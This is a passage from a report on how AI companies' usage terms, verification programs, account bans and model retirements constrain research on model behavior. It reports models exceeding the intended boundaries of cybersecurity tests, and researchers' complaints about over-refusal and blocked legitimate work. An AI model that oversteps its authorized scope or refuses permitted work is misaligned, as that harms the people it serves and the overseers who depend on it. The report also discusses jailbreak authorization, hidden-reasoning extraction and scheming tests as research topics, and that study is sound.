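The clauses matter more for research on memorization, which tests whether a model can reproduce passages from its training data, such as private emails or copyrighted books. Google forbids attempts to extract "the underlying data or models", which on its face covers this work. OpenAI forbids customers from extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", so a researcher who only sends ordinary prompts could argue that the terms permit her work.

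### Answers that researchers may not analyze or share

Customers generally own the answers they receive, but Google has some easily missed exceptions, including Gemini's answers that draw on Google Search. Google forbids customers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" these answers. It permits a few uses, such as evaluating how an application displays them, but makes no exception for academic research. Google presumably wants to stop people from copying its search results in bulk, but taken literally, the clause also forbids studying how often Gemini misreports the news it has just looked up.

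Another exception is Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which let customers of its cloud service use previews only for "evaluation and testing purposes" and bar them from disclosing the output to a third party without Google's written permission. A researcher could test a preview but couldn't quote its answers in a paper without that permission. Google exempts a list of models on its main AI platform, including Gemini 3 Flash, so she would have to check whether the model she is studying is on it.

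Google may use prompts and answers from Gemini's free tier to develop its products, including its machine learning technologies. If our student sent her 40 questions through the free tier, Google could train a later model on them, and she could no longer be sure whether that model's answers reflected its character or its familiarity with her test. She can avoid this by using a paid account. Google gives free users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area the same protection as paying customers.

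### Extra accounts and disguised chatbots

Researchers who audit online services often open several accounts to see whether the service treats users differently. The same method could show whether a chatbot gives different advice to users who seem old or young. Anthropic forbids creating extra accounts to avoid detection, to get around guardrails, or to send similar inputs that break its other rules, but it doesn't forbid extra accounts as such.

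This wording does seem to forbid a researcher from checking whether a company treats her differently from other customers by using an account it can't connect to her. Suppose our student suspects that Anthropic recognizes her account and handles her prompts differently. If she repeated the test from a new account to hide her identity, she would be creating an account to avoid detection. The clause is a sensible way to stop spammers from returning under new names, but it also hinders audits, which may only work if the company doesn't know about them.

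The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement has less about motives and more about administration. It requires accurate account information, which rules out accounts for invented people, and forbids customers from setting up their accounts to avoid usage limits. It also forbids sharing a login, so each member of a laboratory needs their own.

Anthropic forbids giving a banned user access to Claude through another account. If Anthropic banned our student, her supervisor couldn't let her finish the experiment on the laboratory's account.

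Some researchers would rather study the chat app than the API, because most people use the app and it may behave differently. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025, which cover personal Claude accounts, forbid users to "crawl, scrape, or otherwise harvest data" except as the terms permit. A researcher can presumably copy out a few of her own conversations, but using a script to collect 10,000 of them is much harder to defend.

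Experiments with human participants can break a different rule. Anthropic forbids using Claude under a fake persona to convince people that they are talking to a human. Psychologists sometimes deceive participants with an ethics board's approval and explain the deception afterward. A psychologist might do this to test whether people find Claude more persuasive when they think it's a person, but Anthropic exempts only clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. OpenAI likewise forbids using its services to "manipulate or deceive people".

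Anthropic says it has caught state media and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts. That is a strong reason for a general ban, but a weaker one for prohibiting a study in which every participant consents and learns the truth an hour later.

### Cruelty toward a model

Since November 12, Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Its 2024 policy had no such rule, and OpenAI's current policy bans threats and harassment only as part of its rules to protect people.

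Researchers may want to treat a model badly to learn whether insults make it less honest, or whether it responds to threats with anything that looks like distress. Anthropic bans cruelty to Claude, but it explained in its announcement that the rule is for "extreme cases" in which users have "no discernible purpose", and that it doesn't cover "model testing and research" (quoted in Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*).

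A researcher with a written protocol should therefore be safe. But the exemption is in the announcement, not in the policy, which is the document the contract makes binding. In a dispute, she would have to argue that her cruelty wasn't "needless", and could cite the announcement as evidence of what Anthropic meant.

Sood (2026) writes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy is enforced mainly through Claude's ability to end the conversation, and that it doesn't explicitly mention bans for cruelty. But Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation of the policy.

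When Claude ends a conversation early, a researcher learns at what point it left but not what it would have done next. If Claude leaves the harshest conversations most often, the complete ones will give a misleading picture of how it responds to abuse.

According to Goa, Anthropic first gave Claude the ability to end conversations in August 2025 as part of its "exploratory work on potential model welfare", meaning research into whether a model might have interests that matter morally. If the cruelty rule has the same basis, the exemption for research is a little odd. If a model can suffer, a script that runs 10,000 abusive conversations could harm it more than any angry customer could, even if the script is run for research. Committees that review animal experiments ask how many animals a scientist will use and how badly they will suffer, but Anthropic's exemption, as Goa quotes it, contains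 no comparable test.

### Who can give "prior authorization"?

Anthropic's policy requires "prior authorization from Anthropic" for bypassing guardrails and for training on outputs. The policy doesn't name anyone who can give this authorization, and it includes no form, deadline or criteria. It also doesn't commit Anthropic to explaining a refusal, or even to replying. The 2024 policy required an "authorized use-case approved by Anthropic" for jailbreaking and also didn't explain how to get that approval.

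The policy requires "prior" authorization, so a researcher can't run the experiment first and ask afterward. The authorization must come "from Anthropic," not from a university or a cloud provider that resells Claude. It doesn't have to be in writing, but a student who relied on a friendly remark from an Anthropic employee at a conference would have trouble proving later that the work was authorized.

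It's less clear whether a credit grant counts as permission. If our student describes the pleading in her application and Anthropic approves it, the company knew about the plan in advance and paid for it, which would help her in a dispute. But she asked for money, and Anthropic could reasonably reply that it granted nothing more.

OpenAI explains more about how it decides on exceptions. It considers who the partner is, what they want to do, which safeguards will be in place and what they promise about compliance, and it may require written terms. Its one example is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic also allows for special contracts with some government customers. Neither company mentions universities in this part of its policy, so a researcher can't tell whether requests like hers are common.

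OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to explaining its refusals either. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake in enforcing the rules, but refusing an exception isn't obviously such a mistake.

OpenAI grants each exception to one partner for one use, so another laboratory that wants to replicate the study has to apply for its own. OpenAI could refuse that application even if it had no objection to the original result. A researcher whose contract already gives her permission can still rely on it, because "express permissions in applicable agreements" continue to apply, according to OpenAI's summary of the November changes.

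Google warns in its terms that applications with looser safety settings "may be subject to Google's review and approval", but doesn't explain there when it will ask for a review or how long one takes.

### Which of the student's steps need permission?

Our student can begin by asking the models her 40 questions about their values, as many times as she likes. She doesn't need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI for this, and she may publish the answers.

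She should ask both companies before she stages the conversations in which a manager orders the model to mislead a customer or a user pleads with it to do so. With Claude, the manager's order is riskier because it asks for an output that Anthropic might call harmful, which is close to Anthropic's own example of bypassing a guardrail. The pleading may produce only twenty polite refusals. With OpenAI's model, both kinds of conversation might count as "unsolicited safety testing".

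The bans on fraud and deceit are less of a concern, because the researcher deceives no real customers. She can even make the imaginary product an investment fund. Anthropic normally requires a qualified person to review personal investment advice before a client receives it, but it exempts research in which nobody receives the advice.

The researcher may use one model to play the pleading user and another to score the answers, since neither step trains a model. She needs Anthropic's authorization to train a classifier on Claude's scores, or to later train a small model on the transcripts to see whether it picks up Claude's honesty. She may read any reasoning the companies show her but may not try to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides.

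Her request to Anthropic could be a single page. In it, she would say that she is not seeking dangerous information, describe the manager and the pleading user, and give the number of conversations. If nobody answers, she will have to decide for herself whether Claude's honesty counts as a guardrail.

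## When must researchers ask for special approval, and what do they sign?

Researchers must ask for special approval to use a model before its public release or with some of its safeguards relaxed. For early access in 2024, OpenAI asked them to accept four short paragraphs of terms on top of its ordinary contract. Developers ask for much more before relaxing safeguards, including proof of identity, a description of the work and sometimes a promise to pay if something goes wrong. The most detailed public agreements are for biologists and security workers, but they also show people who test models what a developer is likely to want before it lifts a restriction.

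Some models are available only with approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers that model, its most capable for cybersecurity and life-sciences research, only through its verification programs. A researcher studying whether the model's actions match its stated commitments would have to gain access as a security researcher or a biologist.

### Testing a model before its release

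OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to build tests for the company's next models, or to demonstrate under controlled conditions how the models could cause serious harm. The company was interested in "propensities" as well as capabilities, and one of its examples was a test for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its users wouldn't approve of. Our student's study of broken promises might well have qualified. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, applicants had to describe their research and experience, link to their papers and code, and choose between o3 and o3-mini.

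OpenAI limited this access to "safety research" but didn't define the term. Participants couldn't share their access, so a professor who won a place would have needed a second place for her co-author at another university.

OpenAI could read prompts and withdraw features without notice, and it classed the whole service as a beta that it could change, interrupt or cancel. A researcher halfway through 10,000 conversations could have lost access to the model. She could have started again after the public release, but the released version might have behaved differently.

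Participants also agreed not to distill OpenAI's models, try to extract its technology, infringe other people's rights or use outputs "to train a model". The last restriction is stricter than OpenAI's current rule for released models, which bars only training substitutes for its own products. Under the stricter rule, our student could not have trained even a private classifier on o3's answers.

Unusually, participants didn't have to give OpenAI any feedback, though it could use whatever they gave it without restriction. They could have found a serious flaw and not reported it, whereas Cohere requires the safety researchers it funds to report vulnerabilities immediately. Most safety researchers would presumably have told OpenAI anyway, but having no duty to report made them less like unpaid staff.

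The terms contained no clause on publication. OpenAI didn't ask to see papers in advance, but it didn't promise that participants could publish either. Its ordinary business terms still applied, so a careful researcher would have checked whether the confidentiality rules in those terms covered the abilities of an unreleased model. Third-party evaluators usually settle these questions in their individual contracts.

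OpenAI closed applications on January 10, 2025, three weeks after the date of the terms, and has announced no later round on its page about the scheme. The closest equivalent since then is the safety fellowship that began in September 2026. Fellows get a stipend, a mentor and API credits, but OpenAI says they "will not have internal system access". They might get to try a model early, but OpenAI doesn't promise it.

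### What a university promises in OpenAI's biology program

OpenAI lets vetted organizations use its main models for biological work through its Trusted Access for Biology Research program. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* combines the application form with a contract, or "addendum", that becomes part of the organization's main agreement with OpenAI. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's line of models with the strongest biology skills, has a separate application.

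The signer must confirm that she has authority to bind the organization and has obtained all internal approvals. A doctoral student can't do that, and at most universities a professor can't either, so the form will probably go to a contracts office.

The university may use the program only for the activities in its approved application. These can include biosecurity research, so a group that wants to measure how much a model helps with dangerous pathogens could plausibly qualify. But the restriction suits biologists better than people who test models. A biologist designing an enzyme can describe most of the work in advance, while a tester who follows up an unexpected result may go outside the approved use.

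The university also guarantees that its answers on the form are correct and promises to tell OpenAI about any material change. Giving false information or failing to report such a change is a material breach of both the addendum and the university's main agreement. An out-of-date form could therefore endanger the university's ordinary access to OpenAI's models as well as its special access.

OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who might abuse their access, and a named person who oversees use of the program. They must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorized access, or "any terms violations". Taken literally, the last phrase covers even trivial breaches, so a university would have to report a postdoc who ran one query outside the approved project.

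OpenAI may then do whatever it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend access without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions. The addendum gives the university no right to a hearing or an explanation. The words "or its business" give OpenAI more discretion than a safety rule needs, since bad publicity can hurt a business. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version online, and the university accepts the changes if it keeps using the program.

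#### The indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a postdoc uses the laboratory's access for an unapproved project on a toxin, and someone injured as a result sues OpenAI. The university would have to pay for OpenAI's defense and whatever OpenAI owed that person.

The clause sets no maximum. It applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the main agreement, so a liability cap there probably wouldn't limit it. It also covers "any use" of the program's credentials in violation of the terms, whoever the user is. The university could be liable if the postdoc acted alone and against instructions, and perhaps even if a thief used a stolen password.

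Under the indemnity, the university owes nothing for harm from work that stayed within the terms. OpenAI also exempts government entities that cannot legally agree to an indemnity. Some public universities may qualify, depending on the law where they are, but private ones won't.

A university lawyer could reasonably hesitate over an unlimited promise made for one laboratory's experiment. The risk of a claim is probably small, but the access is probably also of little value to the rest of the university. Here, though, the university takes on the risk, whereas our student took on a similar duty to defend the company when she accepted Anthropic's ordinary contract in her own name.

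OpenAI's agreement for cybersecurity has nearly the same wording about accurate forms. OpenAI grants that access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes".

### Anthropic's verification programs

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes Claude's safeguards for security work. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with the three tiers below (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

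| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on computer systems, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
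| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a government ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Universities can apply as organizations. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted client report, that it wants from security firms and from companies' and governments' own testing teams. A computer science group that studies how well Claude writes exploits doesn't clearly fit any of those categories.

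Anthropic ties each approval to one "organization", meaning an account rather than an institution. A laboratory with separate accounts for the Claude app and the API therefore needs two approvals. Collaborators who use their own university's account need their own approval.

One recipient, the company Fintable, posted its approval email online. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), sent on September 2, told the company that Claude would no longer block "dual-use" work (work that could serve defenders or attackers) by default. The change applied only to the uses in Fintable's application. Anthropic said it would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the approval if the company strayed from those uses. It also warned that Claude might still block legitimate requests by mistake, and provided a form for reporting this.

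The email predates the three tiers, but the current conditions are similar. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its sole discretion "if we see activity that violates our policies". This protects researchers slightly more than OpenAI's biology addendum does, because it ties the decision to a violation. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

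The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it wouldn't give our student permission to pressure Claude to break a promise. If she studied malware instead, she could expect an answer in two days, but Anthropic sets no target response time for the authorization she needs.

Biologists have a separate program. In August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for life-sciences research and had enrolled its first participants. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals in the field its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as "more permissive for biology-related work".

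### The complaints of 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, AI researchers objected that it passed some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier Opus model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. A researcher comparing models on biology questions might have reported Opus's results as Fable's if they didn't check which model had answered.

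Anthropic replied in August that it had blocked almost all biology questions on purpose. Its tests had shown that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It said a new filter had cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Fable still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less from the change than people who wanted help with their lab results.

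Security workers had similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* used its title as a term for the burden on defenders when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate work, and advised organizations to track how often their models refuse. Around 100 security researchers also signed an open letter after the US government restricted Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. They were objecting to a government decision rather than to Anthropic's filters, but they similarly argued that the restriction took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

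On August 10, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, a program for security professionals that it had launched in May, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to some members. Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal statements. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware security key. OpenAI planned stronger measures to keep unauthorized people out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

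*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the strongest security features of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI accepted that, for everyone else, its safeguards would interfere with some good work, and warned that they might flag harmless activity, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review a flagged action, but through the API the task stops. This affects researchers more than most people because they generally use the API and need their experiments to run to the end.

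### What testers get when safeguards come off

OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits together. Its figures for Daybreak, which The Next Web reported, show how much that rate depends on whether the developer removes a model's filters or changes its training.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
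| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without the cybersecurity filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, which suggests that Sol refuses them mainly because of its training. A researcher who is granted "relaxed safeguards" therefore needs to ask which safeguards have been relaxed. To learn what the public model would do without its filters, she needs the kind of access that Daybreak Blue provides. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a differently trained model, so her results from it may not apply to the one most people use.

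Even with approval, researchers can't test for the worst behavior. Anthropic prohibits extortion and election interference in every tier of its cybersecurity program. That is sensible for security firms, which don't need help with either, but a safety researcher may want to know how readily Claude would help an extortionist if its safeguards failed. Even Specialized Access doesn't permit her to find out. Government testers have had more freedom, including access to "completely unprotected versions" of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

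People who want to attack the safeguards themselves can also apply to a bug bounty program. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited experienced testers to apply and offered rewards for universal jailbreaks. The program was for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it wouldn't have covered one that only made Claude dishonest.

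Developers also have reason to be careful because a model with fewer safeguards can cause trouble even when its user means well. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. It attributed the incidents to a combination of the test setups, the controls around them and the models' growing abilities. An academic group that asks for similar access should expect questions about where it will run the model as well as who its members are.

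## What happens when a researcher loses an account or a model?

A researcher can lose access to a closed model if the developer closes her account or withdraws the model for everyone. She can appeal an account closure, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to answer by a particular date. She can't appeal the withdrawal of a model, though she will usually get at least two months' notice.

### From a warning to a ban

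According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company looks for violations with its own detection systems and takes reports from users. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or ban them. Anthropic doesn't commit to taking these steps in order. Its usage policy requires only that it "suspect that you may have violated" the rules, a lower standard than the reasonable belief its contract requires for a suspension.

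Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. Our student plans 10,000 conversations in which someone presses Claude to mislead a customer. One such conversation would probably go unnoticed, but if the detection system wrongly flagged 2% of the 10,000, she would have 200 apparent violations, and she doesn't know how many trigger a warning. If she shares an account with her laboratory, a colleague's jailbreak tests count toward the same total.

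OpenAI sends warnings for harmful content and attempts to bypass its safety filters. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* also lists "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" among the causes. A script that sends thousands of nearly identical questions overnight might well look abnormal. OpenAI describes a warning as a notice, not a suspension, but may restrict or permanently deactivate an account if violations continue.

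OpenAI suggests that users avoid warnings by checking their prompts with its Moderations endpoint, a tool that flags problematic text. The student could do this before she starts, but dropping the flagged prompts would skew her results, just as blocked conversations would.

### How to appeal

OpenAI's FAQ for its Researcher Access Program includes the entry "I think my account got banned because of the research I was doing". OpenAI answers that its usual policies still apply, and that safety researchers who believe a warning or suspension "was done in error" should "submit an appeal" through its help center. Grant holders have no separate way to appeal, even though OpenAI has already read and approved their proposals.

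The appeal normally starts from a link in the warning email. OpenAI asks for the user's and organization's ID numbers and any relevant context, which could include the student's approved proposal. It promises to respond "as promptly as possible". Her credits could expire while she waits, in which case she would lose the grant even if her appeal succeeded.

A user who disputes a warning from Anthropic emails the company, while a banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If Anthropic has paused an organization but not the individual member, the member can click a button to request a review. Anthropic currently says its replies are taking longer than normal.

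Banned users can still export their data from Claude, but Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A researcher should therefore save every prompt and answer on her own computer as the experiment runs, along with the date and the exact version of the model.

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared how seven companies treated users who broke their rules. Inflection gave users some justification and had an appeals process. Google gave a justification, but the researchers found no way to appeal. OpenAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had appeals processes, but the researchers found no sign that they gave users a justification. They found neither a justification nor an appeals process at Anthropic, Meta or Cohere.

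Anthropic has had an appeals process since at least the second half of 2024, when appeals first appeared in its statistics. Explanations of warnings and bans have improved less. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general lists of reasons, but neither promises in its help articles to tell a user which prompts caused the problem, so a researcher who has run 10,000 conversations may have to defend all of them.

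### How often do appeals succeed?

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and that report's successors: *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the report for the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
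| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate, partly because Anthropic may have received some appeals in one period and decided them in a later one. The number of bans also grew, from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic is making more mistakes, or that it has become more willing to correct them.

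The error rate among all bans may be far lower than 10.6%. Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in that period, and someone who runs a thousand spam accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some customers with a good case presumably give up, and Anthropic may reject others by mistake.

Anthropic doesn't report suspensions of researchers separately. Nobody outside the companies knows how many researchers they suspend, how often they do so wrongly, or how many of those researchers get their accounts back. The companies may not know either, since they don't need to ask ordinary customers whether they do research. But they know which accounts hold research credits, so they could at least count suspensions among those.

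### Researchers who lost their accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions "in the course of public interest research" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and said Midjourney suspended researchers the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many people lost accounts, what they had been testing, or whether they had broken a reasonable rule. Longpre and colleagues also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their evidence shows that suspensions happened at all four companies, but not that they were common.

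#### Reid Southen and Midjourney

The one case they described involved Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*. In late 2023, he found that a new version of Midjourney would produce an image very similar to a famous still from *Joker*. He quickly got similar results for other films and posted them online. Later that day, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history, according to Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry who wrote about the case the next day. Southen later told VentureBeat that the ban came within eight hours of his investigation and posts.

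Southen and Marcus then continued the experiments together. They first asked for images from particular films by name. Next they used prompts that named no film or character and still got recognizable pictures of Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. Finally, they found that the single word "screencap" produced images that closely resembled film frames. In two weeks they collected hundreds of examples of recognizable characters. The images were useful evidence because they showed that a customer could infringe someone's copyright without meaning to.

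Southen had to open new accounts to do this work, and Midjourney banned those too. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* reports that the company didn't refund his subscriptions. It's unclear whether he lost three accounts or four, because the article describes a ban on a second account and then mentions "two additional accounts", which may include that one. In March 2024, he told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times and that this had cost him nearly $300.

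Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently also changed its terms. It forbade customers to use the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened violators with legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen objected that this could rule out the kind of test they had just done.

They believe that Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. The timing of the first ban supports this, since Southen had only just made the company look bad. But these reports of the bans all depend heavily on Southen, who is also one of Longpre's co-authors. Midjourney might have had an ordinary reason for the later bans, because many companies, including Anthropic today, forbid banned users to return under a new account. A researcher who opens a new account to continue her work after a ban she thinks is unjust can therefore give the company a better reason to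 ban her.

A researcher who loses an account may not be able to open another. Longpre and colleagues mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, so the researcher might need a new card and a new name on the account.

Another artist, Tim Boucher, discovered that Midjourney could generate nude images when he asked it to depict a "dystopian resort". He said he hadn't been trying to break the rules. He told the Daily Dot that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the flaw appeared. Boucher asked for a refund, his earlier images and, under Canadian privacy law, the reason for the ban. He had received no reply when The Debrief published its story.

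Both men were artists with ordinary subscriptions to an image generator. Their cases show what a company can do to someone who publicizes a flaw, but they are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat a university researcher with an approved grant.

#### OpenAI's warnings about o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model whose reasoning it mostly hid from users. Some people asked the model about it and received warnings. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, quotes one that said further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". ("Strawberry" was the model's code name.)

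The users had received a threat but had not lost their accounts, and the threat concerned only one OpenAI model. Still, it showed that asking how a model reasons could be enough to trigger enforcement. OpenAI's current policy is clearer because it bans only particular methods of extracting that reasoning.

#### Complaints from ordinary customers

Many people who complain about bans aren't researchers. In June 2026, Amir6 wrote in *None-US Claude users* that Anthropic had sent an email saying "suspicious signals" suggested a breach of its rules on supported countries. Amir6 had used Claude mainly for business and received two refunds and a chance to export data. On OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported in *False Positive Account Deactivation* that the company's notice contained no link for appeals.

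These complaints show how hard it can be for customers to learn what went wrong, and researchers could face the same problem. But a ban over someone's location has nothing to do with what they asked the model, so adding such cases to a count of suspended researchers would make the companies appear to punish research much more often than anyone has shown.

### When the developer withdraws the model

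A researcher who follows every rule can still lose access to the model she studies. In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a model for writing computer code, as a free beta. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access three days later. Its email, which a customer posted in *Who is still using Codex?*, advised everyone to switch to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Researchers objected that losing Codex would make published work impossible to check. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts, and called this a likely undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere or still in progress. If a researcher repeated one of those experiments on GPT-3.5 and got a different result, she couldn't know whether the original paper was wrong or the new model behaved differently.

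OpenAI soon relented, at least for researchers. A March 21 reply in an online discussion preserved with the posts of jkronand (2023) said that OpenAI would keep Codex available through its Researcher Access Program. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realized how much people liked the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) also reports OpenAI's defense that Codex had always been a free, limited beta with heavy rate limits, unlike the company's widely available models.

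That is a fair reason for software companies not to build a product on Codex, but it is a weaker response to the researchers, who needed the old model to check results they had already published. One person in the online discussion replied that academics should use open models for this reason. Open models would solve the access problem, but they wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know how OpenAI's own models behaved.

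AI Snake Oil also criticized the new arrangement. Researchers, who had been able to use Codex without asking for approval, now had to fill out a form and persuade OpenAI that their research deserved access. OpenAI didn't explain who counted as a researcher or how long they would wait, and it offered the model only "for a limited period of time".

The arrangement seems to have lasted about nine months. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption to the main Codex model on June 2, so the company was still running it then. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model again with a shutdown date of January 4, 2024, which was probably when researchers lost it. Customers who already had it on Microsoft's cloud could expect to keep it until July 5, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

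### How much notice researchers get now

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, down from six months in an earlier version.

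| Model | Announcement | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | March 20, 2023 | March 23, 2023 | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 and o3 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

The last row is odd, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like generally available models, which should get six months. In its list of shutdowns, OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the shorter period.

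Some of the fears of 2023 were exaggerated. OpenAI offered the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, until March 2026, although AI Snake Oil had warned that the company kept dated versions of its models for only three months. Newer models may not last as long. OpenAI will have offered the original GPT-5 for 16 months, less than half the length of a typical doctorate.

Suppose our student ran her experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and sent the paper to a journal. By the time the reviewers asked for another test, Anthropic might already have retired the model. She could run the new test on its successor, but then she would be comparing two models when the reviewers had asked about one. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement.

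Developers can also remove settings that researchers use. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and researchers often set it low to make results easier to repeat. They can still adjust it on some older models through earlier versions of the API, but they can't run newer models at the same low setting.

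OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, which researchers can use to study how extra training changes a model's behavior. It stopped accepting new organizations in May 2026, and its remaining customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o on its own cloud, but only for current customers (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). A laboratory that wants to replicate another group's fine-tuning experiment may therefore be unable to, even while the original group can continue.

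Sometimes the developer gets no notice either. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 one afternoon and disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. ITPro reported that Anthropic had released them to the public only days earlier. Fable was available again by August, but any experiment using either model that afternoon would have stopped partway through.

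### Can researchers still use a retired model?

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers in the Claude app and by request through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to "grant access liberally" and invites anyone who would find the model valuable to apply. This is more generous than OpenAI's arrangement for Codex, since applicants don't have to be researchers and Anthropic hasn't set an end date.

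Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because people found its character unusually interesting to study. It also wanted to act on preferences the model had expressed in a "retirement interview", because it is uncertain whether its models matter morally. Neither reason would necessarily lead it to keep a less interesting model, even one that researchers had used in many published papers. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it hasn't committed to keeping every future model available.

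Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, so it could bring others back later, and it hopes to do so "at some point". OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown and tells them to contact its sales team, but this is unlikely to help a student with $1,000 in credits. Her best chance of using Sonnet 4.5 may be a cloud provider, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. One of them might still offer it, though she would have to pay for it herself.

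## Can the developer review findings before they are published?

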